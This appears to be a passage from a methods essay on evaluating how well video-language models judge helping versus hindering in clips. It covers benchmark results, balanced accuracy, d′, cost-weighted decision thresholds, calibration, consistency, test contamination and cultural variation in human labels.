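*SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has more social content and uses scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human* instead of matched pairs. It has 532 questions, including 185 about cooperation or support and 156 about conflict or harm. Because the story branches with the player's choices, the game shows what would have happened if a character had acted differently, which real footage can't show.

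| Percent correct | People | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a character intended | 93.2 | 83.8 | 85.1 |
| What would have happened otherwise | 88.0 | 62.0 | 50.0 |

Both models did much better on questions about intentions than on those about alternative outcomes. Stronger models now exist, and only 50 questions covered alternative outcomes, but the gap is a good reason to score intention and effect separately.

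### When 91.5% is a poor score

Matched pairs contain equal amounts of help and hindrance, while ordinary footage may contain much more of one. Suppose a model labels 1,000 clips, of which 900 show help and 100 show hindrance:

| | Model answers "help" | Model answers "hindrance" |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of help | 855 | 45 |
| Clips of hindrance | 40 | 60 |

The model labels 915 of the 1,000 clips correctly. Its accuracy of 91.5% is only 1.5 points higher than the score from labeling every clip "help". The model misses 40% of the hindrance clips, and only 57% of the clips it labels "hindrance" (60 of 105) are labeled correctly.

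Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on helping clips and its accuracy on hindering clips. A model that scores 95% on one kind and 60% on the other has a balanced accuracy of 77.5%, while a model that always answers "help" would score 50%.

Neither figure shows whether the model has trouble telling the clips apart or just leans toward "help". For that, we can use d′, the measure that Girard and colleagues applied to friends and strangers:

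d′ = z(share of hindrance detected) − z(share of help mistaken for hindrance)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0.25 for 60% and −1.64 for 5%, so d′, the difference between them, is about 1.9. A model that couldn't distinguish the clips at all would score zero.

With the same d′ and no bias toward either answer, the model would classify about 83% of each kind of clip correctly, assuming that its evidence for the two kinds follows bell curves of equal width.

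| | Leans toward "help" | No lean |
|---|---|---|
| Hindrance missed, of 100 clips | 40 | 17 |
| Help mistaken for hindrance, of 900 clips | 45 | 154 |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 83% |
| Balanced accuracy | 77.5% | 83% |

Removing the lean lowers accuracy and raises balanced accuracy, although the model is no better or worse at telling help from hindrance.

The 60% detection rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 clips of hindrance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%, so another model that detected 65% might not be better. Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side would take roughly 370 clips of hindrance, and adding clips of help wouldn't narrow it.

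Vasileva's accident videos show that a model can be biased toward or against warning and also be poor at distinguishing danger from safety. One second before the annotated start of the danger, Claude Opus 5.5 warned in 57% of clips, while people warned in 25%. Half a second before the accident, Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL warned in only 19% of clips, while people warned in 84%. Both models were also worse than people at rating the risk higher after the danger began than before, so changing how readily they warned would not have been enough to match people.

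### Weighting errors by their cost

Whether the lean toward "help" is a problem depends on how bad it is to miss a case of hindrance compared with raising a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, the leaning model is better, with 85 errors instead of 171. If a miss is ten times as bad and so counts as ten errors, the other model is better, with a total of about 325 instead of 445. The two models are equally good when a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm.

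A model that gives probabilities lets its users choose the balance. They should treat an act as hindrance when

probability of hindrance > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a case of hindering is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a system should flag any case with more than a 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, probability of hindering. A system that alerts a teacher to possible bullying might use a threshold this low because the teacher can check each alert. A system that punishes children automatically should require much stronger evidence. Because the right weights depend on the use, a benchmark should publish both the miss rate and the false alarm rate so that readers can apply their own weights.

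### Confidence and disagreement

The threshold works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. For example, of the acts to which it assigns an 80% chance of being help, about 80% should actually be help.

A model can seem calibrated overall but be overconfident when it predicts hindrance. Suppose the model in the example assigns 91.5% confidence to every answer, which equals its overall accuracy. Its "help" answers are right 95.5% of the time, but its "hindrance" answers are right only 57% of the time, so 91.5% is far too high for them. Researchers should check calibration separately for "help" and "hindrance" answers.

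Evaluators should also test the model on a set of clips that shows hindrance about as often as it occurs in real use. If half of the 1,000 clips showed hindrance and the model's error rates stayed the same, 92% of its "hindrance" answers would be right instead of 57%.

Calibration measures how well a model's probabilities match the truth, which researchers know when they have programmed the agents. Matching the spread of human answers is a different goal. If 12 of 20 viewers call a push help and eight call it hindrance, a model that gives help a 60% chance matches their answers better than one that is certain the push was help, even if the actor was programmed to help.

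Measuring this spread requires many viewers. With 20 people, a figure of 60% typically varies by about 11 percentage points by chance. Vasileva had three raters, and any two of them agreed 82% of the time on whether to warn. Three raters are enough to show that people differ, but too few to show precisely how people's judgments of a single clip divide.

### Rewordings and repeated tries

A model that recognizes help should give compatible answers to "Is blue helping red?" and "Is blue getting in red's way?" *TimeBlind* uses opposite questions like these. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60.2% to 48.2% when credit required correct answers to both questions for both clips in a pair. *CCTVBench* (2026) applies the same method to traffic videos.

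Models can also give different answers to the same question. Kelly and colleagues grouped their simple questions into sets of four close variants and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The best five models averaged 85.8%.

These models were right about 97% of the time on a single try. If their errors fell at random, they would get all 16 tries right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is higher, which means that the errors cluster on certain questions. In a test of helping, such clusters could show which of the six facts a model regularly misses. But consistency has to be measured alongside accuracy, because a model that always answers "help" to the same question is perfectly consistent even if the answer is wrong.

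### Familiar scenes and different viewers

The hill experiment and Heider and Simmel's film appear in many articles and online videos, so a model may have learned the standard interpretation in training and could answer correctly from memory. Testing the model on a scene that looks like the original hill experiment, but with a climber who wants to go down, would reveal this because the remembered answer would be wrong.

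Keeping the test private also helps. Kelly and colleagues released only 112 of their 544 questions. Huang and colleagues had to use a game with many online guides, so they replaced the names in their questions, such as "Connor" with "Agent Alpha". This only partly solves the problem, because a model could still recognize Connor's face. New animations with new shapes would be safer.

Labels based on people's judgments can differ between cultures. Finishing a colleague's work without being asked might look like help in one place and an insult in another. If 90% of viewers in one country call it help and 40% in another do, the average of 65% describes neither group. Researchers should recruit viewers in several places and report each group's answers separately.

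It would also help to separate what happened from whether viewers approve. People from different cultures may agree that the colleague meant to help but disagree about whether it was polite. Even within one culture, the viewers may not be typical. Huang and colleagues used the choice most players had made as the correct answer to each of 21 questions about moral dilemmas. They point out that the players chose to play the game and were responding to its incentives, so their choices don't establish what is right.

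### Asking a model and observing what it does

A model may detect a movement and still answer a question about it wrongly. Kim and colleagues asked a video-language model to compare speeds, with three possible answers. It got 33.7% right, about the same as guessing. But a simple classifier trained on the video component's internal activity got 87% right, so the speed information was present and the language component had not learned to use it. A model with the same video component got 92.8% right after training on questions about clips, with answers that depended on changes such as speed or direction.

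*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes a similar method for models that don't answer questions. It adapts Minimal Video Pairs by training a classifier on each model's internal activity, and still gives credit only for complete pairs. The same method could work for helping, but a classifier trained on hundreds of labeled clips may learn to tell helping from hindering even if the model can't. The classifier should therefore be tested on kinds of help that were absent from its training, such as the sliding wall if it was trained on pushes.

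Even if a model describes a situation correctly, it may still fail to act on that understanding. To test this, researchers could give the model control of a third agent and ask it to help a climber. The model should push the climber up if it has seen the climber try to go up, and push it down or move out of the way if it has seen the climber try to go down. As with the other pairs, the model would get credit only for acting correctly in both cases.

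Without the instruction to help, a model might leave the climber alone because it had no reason to step in, rather than because it misunderstood the scene. The model should also have to push the climber to a marked spot in a separate trial, because a model that can't control the agent well enough could fail to help even if it understood the scene.
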